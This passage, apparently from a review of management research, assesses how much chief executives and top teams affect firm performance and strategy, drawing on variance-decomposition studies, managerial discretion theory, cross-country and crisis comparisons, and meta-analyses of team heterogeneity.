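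Subtracting the random data's 11% from the real data's 18.0% takes away too much. All of the variance in the random data is noise, and the executives' averages account for 11% of it. In the real data, perhaps 54% of the variance is noise, and 11% of that is only about 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 points from 18.0% leaves roughly 12%.

Quigley and Graffin made this kind of correction with a standard statistic. R-squared is the share of variance that a model accounts for, and it can never fall when researchers add another category, even a useless one. Adjusted R-squared penalizes each addition. For *n* observations and *k* added categories, it is

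1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1).

For the random data, the whole model had an R-squared of 18.0% and an adjusted R-squared of zero. Chief executives contributed 13.0% to adjusted R-squared in the real data and 0.0% in the random data.

They also used a multilevel model, which groups years by executive, executives by firm and firms by industry. It estimates how much executives differ beyond what yearly noise alone would produce, rather than fitting a separate average for each one.

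| Study and method | CEO effect, real data | CEO effect, random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza (2014), R-squared | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, R-squared | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Shares of variance can make an effect sound smaller than it is. Quigley and Graffin's 21.8% corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points in return on assets, in a sample where the average return was about 4.6%. At a firm with $1 billion in assets, replacing an average chief executive with one who is a standard deviation better would add $37 million a year to profits. Even Fitza's 3.9% would mean about $16 million a year by the same calculation. These dollar figures assume that the executives cause the differences, which none of these methods can establish.

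### Luck that lasts

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, replies that better statistics do not remove the problem. After allowing for the effects of industry, year and firm, he divides the rest of a firm's performance into a part due to the executive's abilities and a part due to chance. He argues that no proper method should count chance as the executive's influence, since it is by definition outside the executive's control. He reports that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects firms, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from that of chance, whichever method researchers use.

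Fitza explains that the random numbers in his first simulation were independent of one another, so a lucky year did not make the next year any more likely to be lucky. This is probably the assumption that most needs changing, because real luck often lasts. If a court strikes down a rival's patent, Halden may earn more for several years, and if those years fall within one executive's tenure, the higher earnings look like the result of good management.

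If an executive serves for four years and luck is independent from year to year, averaging over the tenure leaves 25% of the variance due to luck. But if each year's luck has a correlation of 0.6 with the previous year's, and the correlation fades at the same rate over longer gaps, 59% is left. In a multilevel model that assumes independence, the excess over 25% is counted as a CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin's 0.1% therefore shows only that their model can handle short-lived luck.

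Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not accounted for luck that coincides with a chief executive's tenure. They gave the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors. Because luck can also hide an executive's ability, they thought its effects would most likely cancel out over a large number of executives.

Luck that is unrelated to ability cancels out in the average return, but it always increases the apparent differences between chief executives, even though it makes some able ones look ordinary. Suppose half of all chief executives raise returns by 2 points and half lower them by 2, so that the variance among them is 4. If each also has luck that lasts the whole tenure and adds or subtracts 1 point with equal odds, their records become +3, +1, −1 and −3, and the variance rises to 5.

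How much luck inflates estimates of the CEO effect depends on how long it lasts. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a multilevel model that allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's result to resemble the last. They conclude that Fitza's claim that the CEO effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance is unwarranted. Hambrick and Quigley cite a 2003 study by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar of executives who had run two firms, which found that their effects on return on assets at one firm were correlated with their effects at the other. Luck at one firm should not affect an executive's results at the next. However, people who get a second such job are unusual and may not represent chief executives in general.

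### Judging executives by what they inherited

Hambrick and Quigley think the usual method understates the CEO effect. They imagine a firm that earns 4% a year under its first chief executive, who serves for five years, 8% under the second, who serves for ten, and 4% under the third, who serves for five. The firm's average over the twenty years is 6%. The second executive doubled the return, but her effect is measured against an average that her decade raised, so it comes out as 2 points instead of 4. If her successor had kept the return at 8%, the average would have been 7% and her measured effect only 1 point. They also note that Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, rates as a poor chief executive under the usual method.

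Their alternative, "CEO in context", compares executives' results with the condition of the firm they took over. Hambrick and Quigley replace the firm's long-run average with its return on assets in the two years before the executive started. They also measure the firm's health by comparing its ratio of market value to book value with the industry's median. They replace the industry's long-run average with the industry's return in the same year, excluding the firm itself.

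One study applied three methods to the same 830 chief executives at 315 large American firms. The CEO effect was 16.3% with the usual sequence, 20.4% with a multilevel model and 38.5% with CEO in context. The firm's share fell from 29.8% with the usual sequence to 12.1%.

Part of this increase comes from chance. Without the firm averages, each executive adds a new average to the model, and 830 such averages across 4,866 firm-years would explain about 17% of the variance in random data. Adjusting for this would lower Hambrick and Quigley's 38.5% to roughly 30%. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, confirmed this on 33,996 firm-years. Their CEO effect was also high, but fell markedly, to about a third of the variance, when they used adjusted R-squared. It was smaller in larger firms and for executives who served longer. The tenure result could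 arise because luck has more time to balance out, or because executives make their biggest changes early.

The adjustment also cannot fully account for a firm's lasting advantages, such as a good location, which its last two years of profit and its share price may not fully reflect. Because the model includes no average for the firm, these advantages count toward whoever is in charge. A new executive who takes over after two unusually bad years may also seem to have caused the recovery when profits return to normal. Rönkkö and colleagues argue that recent findings of a much larger CEO effect are spurious. Hambrick and Quigley rightly object that the usual method judges executives against a standard that includes their own results, but their figure is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

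### The rest of the top team

All of these studies leave out the chief executive's colleagues. *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) included them, using data on 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers at American firms from 2004 to 2017. Averaged over six groups of industries, chief executives accounted for 9.8% of the variance in return on assets and other managers for 7.4%. The difference was marginally significant (p = 0.08), and in one group, which included health and legal services, the other managers accounted for more.

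Managers whom the chief executive had appointed accounted for 5.7%, and inherited managers for 1.9%. Under chief executives who had served more than six years, the inherited managers' share was 0.3%. A chief executive may therefore affect results partly by choosing colleagues, which would fit Thompson's view that the central figure is the person who can manage the coalition. But long-serving chief executives also have fewer inherited managers left, which alone could explain the smaller share.

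These figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests. A firm's return for a given year appears once for every manager on its team, so the 46,721 records contain far fewer separate returns. The model also has no terms for the firm or the year, so a boom that coincides with one person's tenure can look like that person's doing.

### Predicting results the model has not seen

In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) criticize almost all earlier studies for testing their models on the same data they had used to fit them. A model can fit chance patterns in old data that will not recur. Using 20 years of data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives, they therefore tested whether adding information about the chief executive to information about the firm improved predictions for data the model had not seen. It did not improve them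 substantively, and close to 100 other models with different algorithms and specifications gave consistent results.

This is strong evidence against treating a chief executive's past record as a guide to a firm's future profits. It is weaker evidence that chief executives have no effect, because a real effect can be hard to detect in a few years of results. Suppose executives account for 20% of the variance that remains after allowing for the firm, yearly luck accounts for the other 80%, and we have four years of results for each executive. If we use each executive's average, unadjusted, as our forecast, our predictions are no better than if we had ignored the executive. The best use of the same records would reduce the squared error by only 10%.

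A much larger effect should have been visible. In Hambrick and Quigley's data, chief executives account for about half of the variance that context does not explain. If that half were entirely a real effect of chief executives, even using four-year averages without adjustment would reduce the squared error by more than a third. The failure to find a substantive gain therefore counts against the highest estimates more than against those of about 10%.

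This test could miss even a large effect. If a chief executive has already raised profits, a model that includes last year's profits may predict no better when the executive's name is added, even though the executive caused the improvement. The test also cannot show what would have happened if the board had appointed someone else, which is why some researchers study unexpected deaths of chief executives instead. Quigley (2017) lists the large unexplained share and the confounding of firm, industry and executive among the limits of variance decomposition.

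### Performance and goals

Even a perfect estimate of the CEO effect on profits would be only indirect evidence about who sets a firm's goals. Suppose Halden's new chief executive, the engineer, moves $10 million a year from sales to sensors, and the firm goes on earning 8%. She has changed its goals, but a study of returns would show no effect. The CEO effect can also be large when someone else sets the goal. If a parent company demands a 15% return from a subsidiary, a capable chief executive might earn 17% and a poor one 9%.

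Profits also depend on rivals, customers and luck, so they reflect a chief executive's decisions only indirectly. The chief executive's influence is easier to see in choices where a firm loses little by picking one option over another. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle discuss borrowing as an example in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components*. Some research suggests that a firm can borrow far more or less than the ideal amount and lose only a little value. If so, the market does little to correct the choice, and the amount of debt may reflect the chief executive's own preferences. They found large CEO effects on firm value and its components, including the use of debt. However, lenders also influence how much a firm borrows, as Ramos suggested when he found more debt at European companies with older managers.

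Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, studied corporate social responsibility, meaning what a firm does for employees, communities or the environment beyond what the law requires. This reflects a firm's goals more directly than profit does, because spending on it is largely voluntary. The researchers used ratings from two agencies, KLD and Asset4. KLD records strengths and concerns in areas such as pollution, product safety and treatment of staff, and the researchers subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get a score. The KLD sample covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 American firms, and the Asset4 sample covered 380 chief executives.

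The study used the CEO-in-context method with adjusted R-squared, and measured each executive against the firm's rating, profitability and spare resources in the two years before the executive took over.

| Factor | KLD ratings | Asset4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Industry | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| Firm, as the executive inherited it | 33.8% | 42.7% |
| Chief executive | 29.8% | 30.3% |

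The CEO effect was close to 30% on both ratings, even though the agencies measure responsibility differently. It was fairly steady across the types of conduct KLD records, ranging from 21.2% for concerns as a whole to 28.3% for a firm's dealings with its community. Inherited conditions still accounted for more than the CEO did, so the sceptics are right that much of a firm's conduct carries over from one leader to the next.

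A board might decide to make the firm more responsible and appoint a new chief executive as part of the same plan. The researchers separately examined 359 successions in which the previous executive had died, fallen ill or retired at a normal age, and found a CEO effect of 26.9%. Boards are less likely to have timed these successions to fit such a plan, but they still chose the successors.

Wernicke and colleagues go too far in saying that chance does not affect how much a firm does. An oil spill or a lawsuit can prompt a firm to spend money on safety, and its rating may stay higher for years, which raises the same problem as long-lasting luck does for profits. Their method also doesn't include an average for each firm, so gradual changes that began before an executive arrived may count as the executive's work. The ratings record what a firm did but not who wanted it. A firm's score could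 rise by the same amount whether its executive cares about pollution or its largest customer insists on cleaner factories.

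## When executives have room to choose

An average CEO effect of 10% or 20% could mean that every chief executive matters a little, or that some matter a great deal and others hardly at all. In a 1987 article, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed that an executive's influence depends on managerial discretion, the range of choices open to them. If so, the sceptics would be right about firms whose leaders have few choices, and upper echelons theory would hold for firms whose leaders have many.

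In their theory, an action is open to an executive only if the executive thinks of it and powerful people, such as owners, lenders and regulators, either accept it or cannot block it. Suppose Halden's new chief executive thinks of ten ways to spend $10 million. The firm's lenders would block three and its regulator another two, which leaves five. A less imaginative executive might think of only four and, if the lenders blocked one, would have three left.

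Executives with discretion do not have to use it. Hambrick and Finkelstein wrote that "discretion allows change and variations but does not ensure it" (quoted in Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2022, *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*). The theory therefore makes a firmer prediction about executives with little discretion than about those with a lot. It would count against the theory if the heads of tightly regulated firms had very different effects on results, but if the heads of unregulated firms all did much the same, a defender could say that they had chosen to.

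### Where discretion comes from

Hambrick and Finkelstein traced discretion to the firm's task environment, the organization itself and the executive. The table lists the main factors under each.

| Source | More discretion | Less discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Task environment | Products that can differ from rivals', fast growth, unstable demand | Regulation, powerful customers or suppliers |
| Organization | Spare cash, talented managers, a weak board | Large size, an entrenched culture, heavy investment in plant |
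| Executive | High aspirations, tolerance of ambiguity, complex thinking, political skill | Commitment to existing policies |

A natural gas distributor has little room to differ from other distributors. A regulator usually approves its prices, and most of its money is in pipes, so its chief executive cannot double the price or move the network to a richer city. The chief executive can still decide how much to borrow or how often to inspect the pipes. By contrast, the head of a computer maker in the 1980s could build large machines for banks or small ones for homes, design the processor or buy it, and sell through shops or a sales force.

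Sceptics cite Lieberson and O'Connor's 1972 study for its modest overall effect, but it also found differences of this kind. Quigley and Hambrick point out in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (2015) that leaders accounted for more of the variance in industries that advertise heavily than in commodity industries. Leaders also accounted for more in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones.

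An executive's discretion is the range of choices open to them, which is different from their power relative to rivals. The head of a gas distributor may prevail over colleagues in every argument and still have little to decide, while the head of a software firm may have dozens of options but repeatedly lose votes to a co-founder. Discretion and power often go together, because a powerful executive can carry out plans that others would like to stop. *Competitiveness and managerial discretion* cites earlier studies that link discretion to chief executives' power and to more variable performance.

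### Measuring discretion

Nobody can directly observe how many choices an executive has. In *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995) asked a panel of academics to rate how much latitude different industries give their managers. The academics' ratings were highly consistent, and a panel of security analysts, who study companies for investors, agreed strongly with them. The ratings also closely matched objective indicators based on the factors Hambrick and Finkelstein had proposed. Researchers can take such indicators, for example sales growth and the share of a firm's assets in plant and equipment, from published accounts.

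The agreement between the panels shows that the ratings are reliable, but both panels could have made the same mistake. Computer firms had famous founders whose decisions the business press covered heavily. An academic or analyst might have rated executives' discretion in the industry as high because its leaders seemed to matter, and using that rating to explain why they mattered would be circular. The objective indicators reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Fast growth and unstable demand may give executives more options, but they also make profits vary no matter who is in charge.

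Industry ratings also don't capture the discretion that comes from executives themselves. An imaginative executive may create options that others in the same industry do not see. If a researcher measured this discretion afterwards, by counting the unusual things the executive did, the theory would be true by definition. To avoid this, the researcher would have to test executives' imagination or tolerance of ambiguity before they took office.

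### A test in three industries

Finkelstein and Hambrick (1989), in *Top Management Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes*, directly tested upper echelons theory's prediction that longer-serving top teams change strategy less. The working paper, which became a journal article in 1990, covered 100 firms in computers, where managers had high discretion, chemicals, where they had a moderate amount, and natural gas distribution, where they had little. It measured strategic persistence by how little a firm changed the way it used its resources from year to year.

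Firms with longer-serving teams had more persistent strategies, and both their strategies and their performance were closer to what was typical for their industry. These relationships were strongest where managers had high discretion. These findings are better evidence about goals than a study of profits would be.

However, three industries are a small basis for a claim about discretion. Computers differ from gas distribution in growth, technology and the age of firms, and any of these could change how tenure relates to strategy. Success could also produce the same pattern. A computer firm with a winning product has good reason to keep both its strategy and its managers, while one with a failing product may replace both. There is much less variation to explain among gas distributors that keep their regulated customers whether or not their strategy succeeds.

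### Differences between countries

Chief executives may also have more latitude in some countries than in others. Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared the United States, Germany and Japan. They argued that national values, patterns of share ownership and board governance all affect how far an executive can depart from what others expect. The CEO effect was far greater in American firms than in Japanese ones. They attributed this to how much leeway each culture gives individuals and how well it tolerates uncertainty and risk.

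*Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011) extended the comparison to 15 countries. Executives had the most discretion in the United States. Sweden ranked sixth, and Japan and South Korea were among the countries where executives had little. Chief executives had more impact on firm performance in countries with more discretion. The results suggest that national institutions influence this impact at least partly by giving executives more or less discretion.

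Other researchers have measured national discretion in a similar way. *The More You Value, the Less You Practice*, for example, used management consultants' ratings of 18 countries to study the influence of culture. These ratings raise the same worry as the industry ratings, because consultants may judge a country's executives to have more latitude partly because they are prominent.

The estimates for individual countries can also rest on few firms. Crossland and Hambrick (2011) estimated the CEO effect on return on assets in Sweden at 9.9%, using ten years of data on 25 very large companies. Quigley and colleagues later studied 178 publicly traded Swedish firms over 17 years and found an effect of 16.6%. They think the smaller figure is unsurprising because executives can change less in larger firms. If so, part of the difference between two countries' estimates could come from differences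 in the size of the firms sampled.

A small CEO effect in Japan could also mean that boards there choose among people with similar careers. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether results changed more at Japanese firms that appointed outsiders.

### Sixty years of American firms

In the 1950s, observers described American chief executives as bland and interchangeable. By the 1990s some were celebrities, and boards paid them several times as much as the executives below them. Quigley and Hambrick asked whether chief executives had also come to matter more. They collected data on 1,015 firms and 2,732 chief executives in 30 industries from 1950 to 2009, a total of 18,467 firm-years.

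The CEO effect on return on sales was 4.1% in the first twenty years, 10.9% in the next twenty and 16.2% in the last twenty. It also rose for return on assets and for the ratio of market value to book value. New industries did not cause the increase, since the results hardly changed when Quigley and Hambrick used only the 15 industries that were in the data throughout. The length of time they observed each executive also stayed about the same, between five and six years.

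They suggest three possible causes. From the late 1970s, investors demanded higher returns, which pushed executives toward bolder moves. Competition sped up, so good and bad decisions had larger consequences. Executives also gained new options, such as foreign markets, outsourcing and alliances with other firms. Only the last cause clearly gives executives more choices. Pressure from investors may even have narrowed their choice of goals, since executives who had balanced the interests of several groups now had to put shareholders first.

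The increase could also reflect noisier performance. The table divides the variance in return on sales, and its last row compares the chief executive's share with all the variance that the year, the industry and the firm do not explain.

| Share of variance in return on sales | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, industry and firm | 83.6% | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
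| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Chief executive, as a share of what context leaves | 25% | 20% | 27% |

The last row barely changes between the first period and the last. If executives had kept the 25% share they had in 1950–1969, their effect in 1990–2009 would have been about 15%, close to the 16.2% that Quigley and Hambrick found. So nearly all of the increase comes from the declining influence of context. Some of it is probably chance. With 1,355 executives in the 7,086 firm-years of the last period, the executives' averages could capture up to 19% of any yearly noise.

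Quigley and Hambrick's multilevel model, which excludes short-lived luck from the executive effect, also shows an increase in executives' share of the variation, from 8.6% to 20.3% and then 26.4%. Over the same periods, the standard deviation of return on sales grew from 3.9 to 12.4 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the typical difference between executives grew from roughly 1 point to 6 and the unexplained variation from 1.6 points to 9, so both became between five and six times as large.

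The increase is therefore more than an artifact of fitting averages to noise. But the figures would look the same if executives had gained discretion and used it to take bigger risks, or if lucky and unlucky events had become larger and some had lasted for most of an executive's tenure. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a direct measure of discretion for each decade, which the study does not include.

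### Private and public firms

Most studies of the CEO effect cover firms listed on a stock exchange, because their accounts are public. Sweden also requires private firms to file accounts, so Quigley and colleagues could compare 1,501 private firms with 178 listed ones from 1997 to 2013. All had at least 250 employees.

Chief executives accounted for 23.8% of the variance in return on assets at the private firms and 16.6% at the public ones. The gap was wider among 174 firms of each kind matched by industry, profitability and total assets, with chief executives accounting for 27.6% at the private firms and 16.4% at the public ones.

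The theory of discretion could also have explained the opposite result. Quigley and colleagues had listed reasons why leaders of private firms might have more latitude, such as less regulation and no quarterly targets from investors. They had also listed reasons why they might have less, including scarcer capital and a few strong owners who can overrule a chief executive. The private firms did have less slack and more debt, which should have limited their executives. If discretion explains the result, freedom from the stock market must have outweighed both limits, but nobody measured that freedom.

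Private firms' profits were also less predictable in general. In the full samples, chief executives accounted for about 35% of the variance that context did not explain, at both private and public firms. The CEO effect differed because lasting differences between firms explained much more of the variance among public firms. The matched samples are somewhat better evidence that private firms' leaders matter more, because there chief executives accounted for 38% of the remaining variance at private firms and 33% at public ones.

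### The financial crisis

A recession leaves executives less room to choose. Customers buy less, banks lend less, and firms spend their spare cash on staying in business. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues therefore expected the CEO effect on profitability to fall during the global financial crisis and recover afterwards (*Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, 2024). They studied American and Chinese firms from 2003 to 2017, and dated the crisis to 2008–2011 in the United States and a year later in China. In China they looked at the chair of the board, who usually represents the controlling shareholder and makes the main decisions.

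| CEO effect | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, return on assets | 18.9% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| United States, market-to-book ratio | 17.2% | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| China, return on assets | 33.7% | 14.7% | 27.2% |
| China, market-to-book ratio | 8.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

The CEO effect on profitability fell and recovered in both countries, as Kleindienst and colleagues had predicted. The effect on the market-to-book ratio moved the other way. They had predicted this too, reasoning that investors who can no longer rely on a firm's recent accounts pay more attention to who is leading it. If they are right, a large CEO effect on share prices may reflect investors' beliefs more than executives' latitude.

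The results for return on assets support the theory less than the percentages suggest. American firms' returns varied more during the crisis, so nearly the same difference between executives made up a smaller share of the total variation. The typical difference between American chief executives was about 4.3 percentage points of return before the crisis, 4.2 during it and 4.0 afterwards. In China, the leader's share fell by 19 points while the firm's share rose by 19. This could happen if the model did not separate the two effects well, since many firms keep the same leader throughout a four-year period. The American figures for return on sales are more persuasive, because the difference between executives did shrink, from about 9.7 points to 6.6.

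Kleindienst and colleagues also split firms by whether they had entered the crisis with plenty of cash and little debt. In the United States, the CEO effect on return on assets fell by 8.1 points at the firms with more resources and by 15.7 points at the others. The pattern was similar in China and fits the claim that slack gives executives latitude. However, both halves of the American sample began with a CEO effect of about 24%, higher than the 18.9% for the whole sample, while both halves of the Chinese sample began well below the figure for the whole. The estimates may therefore be too unstable for a fine comparison.

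By contrast, Noam Wasserman and colleagues had argued in 2010 that leaders matter most when opportunities are scarce. The disagreement may partly depend on which outcome is considered. When cash runs short, a chief executive may have little influence over profits but still have to decide whether to close a laboratory or a sales office.

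## Whether the makeup of the top team predicts strategy

Hambrick and Mason applied upper echelons theory to whole top teams, and Finkelstein and Hambrick later tested whether team tenure mattered. Other researchers have asked whether team heterogeneity matters, meaning how much members differ in age, tenure, education, function or other traits. There are equally good reasons to expect heterogeneity to help or hinder a firm that needs a new strategy.

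### More options, less agreement

Executives with different careers have different knowledge and contacts. If they share what they know, they should see more options and more of the flaws in each. Homberg and Bui (2013), in *Top Management Team Diversity*, call this the information-decision-making perspective. They contrast it with the similarity-attraction perspective, in which people are wary of unfamiliar colleagues and identify more easily with those who resemble them. On this view, a mixed team would share less information, argue more and take longer to decide.

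Six engineers at Halden Instruments might agree on a new sensor in an afternoon without considering a distributor. If a banker and a former salesman replaced two of them, the team would probably discuss both ideas, but might not have reached a decision after six months.

Both views can be right, because the first is mainly about finding options and the second is mainly about agreeing on one. The overall effect on strategy would then depend on what is holding the firm back. A newcomer with a different background could greatly help a team that has run out of ideas, but may only add another proposal if the team already has several good ones and cannot choose among them.

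### Measuring heterogeneity and strategic change

For traits that come in categories, such as function, researchers often use the Blau index. They work out the share of the team in each category, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from 1:

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

where each *p* is one category's share and *k* is the number of categories. Suppose a team has six executives, three from finance, two from engineering and one from sales. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and their squares add up to 0.39, so the index is about 0.61. If we picked an executive at random, put the name back and picked again, there would be a 61% chance of getting people from two different functions. The index is 0 when everyone comes from the same function, and with three functions it cannot exceed 0.67.

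The index doesn't reflect which functions the executives come from. A team of three engineers, two salespeople and an accountant also scores 0.61, although that team would probably want to run the firm differently. The index also gives every executive equal weight, however much power each has.

Studies mainly measure strategic change as a change in either a firm's diversification, meaning how widely its business is spread across industries, or how it allocates money, for example between research and advertising. Halden's research budget fell from $12 million to $9 million while its spending on sales rose from $10 million to $18 million, so research fell from 55% to 33% of the combined total, a shift of about 21 percentage points. If a later team moved the money back, a researcher who recorded only the size of the shift would again write down 21 points. Researchers can use such a measure to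 show that mixed teams change strategy more than uniform ones do, but not to learn what the teams were trying to achieve.

### Large firms and airlines

Margarethe Wiersema and Karen Bantel published one of the best-known studies in 1992. They measured strategic change in large American firms as the absolute change in their level of diversification. Firms changed more when their top executives were younger, had more education and had spent less time at the company. Among the differences within teams, variety in what the executives had studied stood out, and firms with more of it also changed more.

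Firms also changed more when team members had served together for longer. This fits the idea that familiarity makes agreement easier. The result for fields of study fits the idea that differences bring in more options. But diversification is a narrow measure of strategy, because a firm that moved half its research budget into sales without entering or leaving an industry would count as unchanged.

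Hambrick, Cho and Chen (1996), in *The influence of top management team heterogeneity on firms' competitive moves*, came closer to separating the two predictions. They followed 32 American airlines for eight years and recorded many competitive moves, distinguishing an airline's own initiatives from its responses to rivals. They reasoned that these are different kinds of decision. An airline can take its time over opening a new route, but a response three weeks after a rival cuts fares may come too late.

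Airlines whose executives differed more in function, education and time with the company were more likely to initiate competitive moves, and their moves and responses to rivals were larger. But they were slower to act and to respond, and less likely to respond at all. Overall, more varied teams were associated with gains in market share and profits.

These results are what we would expect if mixed teams had more ideas and more trouble agreeing. The net benefit may not carry over to industries where slow replies do more harm. The data cover the moves but not the meetings that led to them, so the black-box objection to upper echelons theory applies here too.

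### What pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average relationship and find when it is stronger or weaker. No one seems to have finished a meta-analysis of team heterogeneity and strategic change. Horner (2024), in *The Relationship Between Leadership Team Diversity Characteristics and Strategic Change*, planned one for a doctorate and listed studies that had found positive and negative relationships. The completed meta-analyses cover related outcomes, mostly profit, decision quality and innovation.

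A meta-analysis by Certo, Lester and colleagues (2006), *Top management teams, strategy and financial performance*, found modest support for direct links between teams' traits and financial results, and signs that the links depended on other factors. Homberg and Bui report that it used 27 studies from 1992 to 2002, and they describe the average effects in this and another meta-analysis as ranging from small negative to small positive.

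Homberg and Bui collected 263 estimates from 53 studies published between 2000 and 2010. Some studies measured financial performance, and others measured what Homberg and Bui call qualitative performance, such as how thoroughly executives weighed a decision. The second group also included work on strategic reorientation, in which a firm changes its strategy and at least two of three other things (structure, power and control) within two years. This group is therefore the closest these meta-analyses of heterogeneity and performance come to studying strategic change. Homberg and Bui found no genuine average effect of heterogeneity in either group.

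Saeed, Alasadi and colleagues (2024), in *Top management team attributes and corporate entrepreneurship*, pooled 57 studies of innovation, new ventures inside existing firms, and strategic renewal, in which a firm rearranges its resources to revive its business. Team diversity, tenure, and general education and experience had little or no effect on these activities, although the researchers had predicted that more diverse teams would do more of them. Larger teams did make a difference, as did entrepreneurial experience and skills, and transformational leaders, who motivate people with a vision of the future. The relationships also varied with how much discretion executives had in the firm's country. The researchers still advise managers that more diverse teams can help firms find opportunities, which goes further than their results.

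Chief executives' traits have a better record of predicting strategy. *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2016), which drew on 308 studies, found that chief executives' tenure, education, earlier career and positive self-view were all significantly related to their firms' strategic actions, and that those actions were related to later performance. Age was related to later performance but did not appear among the traits linked to strategic actions. Wang's *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Performance?*, which seems to be an earlier summary of the project, also listed a positive self-view among the predictors of performance, but the published abstract does not. The finding for that trait may therefore depend on choices made in the analysis.

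With samples this large, variables can be "significantly related" even when the relationship is very weak. With 10,000 firms, a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant even though it accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance.

### How much a small correlation explains

Research on teams of all kinds provides a benchmark for top teams. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) searched in 13 languages and analysed 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. Differences in demographics, in jobs and tenure, and in how people think each had a positive average relationship with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1, which the team had set as the smallest that would matter in practice.

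Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one measure explains in the other. The table shows this share for the 0.1 threshold and for results from earlier meta-analyses that Wallrich and colleagues summarize.

| Relationship | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold used by Wallrich and colleagues | 0.10 | 1% |
| Job-related differences and performance | 0.05 | 0.25% |
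| Differences in personality, values and culture, and performance | −0.01 | 0.01% |
| The same differences and conflict | 0.14 | 2% |
| The same differences and good teamwork | −0.13 | 1.7% |

If heterogeneity had a correlation of 0.1 with performance, a team that was more mixed than most would have about a 53% chance of doing better than most. An investor with money in hundreds of firms might find that useful, but it would barely help predict how any one firm will perform.

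Any single trait also explains little compared with the CEO effect, which suggests that it captures only a small part of what separates one leader from another. If chief executives account for 10% of the variance in profit, an ideal measure of everything that makes one executive's record differ from another's, including any luck that lasts through a tenure, would have a correlation of about 0.32 with profit. The comparison is rough, because most studies of the CEO effect first remove lasting differences between firms.

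Poor measurement probably accounts for some of the gap. Suppose differences in executives' thinking correlate at 0.3 with strategic change, and the Blau index of their functions correlates at 0.3 with those differences. If the index is related to strategic change only through those differences, its correlation with strategic change will be just 0.09. A small correlation for heterogeneity is therefore better evidence that the index measures executives' thinking poorly than that their thinking doesn't matter.

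### Strategy and profit

We expect a team's makeup to affect strategy more than profit, because executives choose the strategy but don't control how much profit it earns. If team heterogeneity had a correlation of 0.2 with strategic change, and strategic change had a correlation of 0.2 with profit, heterogeneity would have a correlation of only 0.04 with profit through this route alone. Similarly, the earlier results on personality, values and culture show clearer links to conflict and teamwork than to performance.

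Strategic change can also be bad for profit. Schepker, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance*, combined 60 samples covering 13,578 successions. Chief executives hired from outside changed strategy more than those promoted from within. This change lowered performance in the long run, whereas insiders improved it. The outsiders evidently affected what their firms did, but a researcher looking only for higher profits would have missed this. However, boards may hire outsiders because they already want a new strategy.

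There is still little evidence that heterogeneity matters more for strategy than for profit, though the expectation is reasonable. The airline study found effects on both. Homberg and Bui found no average effect on financial results or their broader group of decision measures, and the result for corporate entrepreneurship was little better.

### Publication bias

Journals may prefer statistically significant results, so researchers may not submit the others. Homberg and Bui tested for this bias using each estimate's *t*-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If heterogeneity had a real average effect, more precise studies should produce larger *t*-values. But the *t*-values tended to be about 0.8 however precise the study was, as we would expect if weak or negative results were going unpublished.

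In a study of 100 firms, a bias of 0.8 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. Many of the average correlations in this literature are no larger than that, so bias could account for them completely. Small studies might also have covered firms where heterogeneity really mattered more, which could produce some of the same pattern.

Wallrich and colleagues, by contrast, found that their main results held up when they allowed for publication bias. The two findings are compatible because Homberg and Bui used only articles in leading management journals, where the pressure for striking results is probably greater, while Wallrich and colleagues studied many kinds of teams. Both found an average effect too small to be of much practical use.

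### Who counts as the top team

Homberg and Bui quote a definition of the top team that depends on how influential executives are. Researchers can rarely observe influence, so they tend to rely on job titles. In the example with six executives, leaving out the head of sales lowers the Blau index from 0.61 to 0.48, while adding a head of law and a head of personnel to the original six raises it to 0.75. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same firm's team is fairly uniform or very mixed because they counted different executives.

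Horner points out that researchers have also applied upper echelons theory to boards of directors, chief executives and combinations of these groups with the top team. Differences among members may have quite another effect on a board that meets eight times a year than on executives who work together every day. Pooling studies of these different groups makes a real relationship harder to detect.

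### Effects that cancel out

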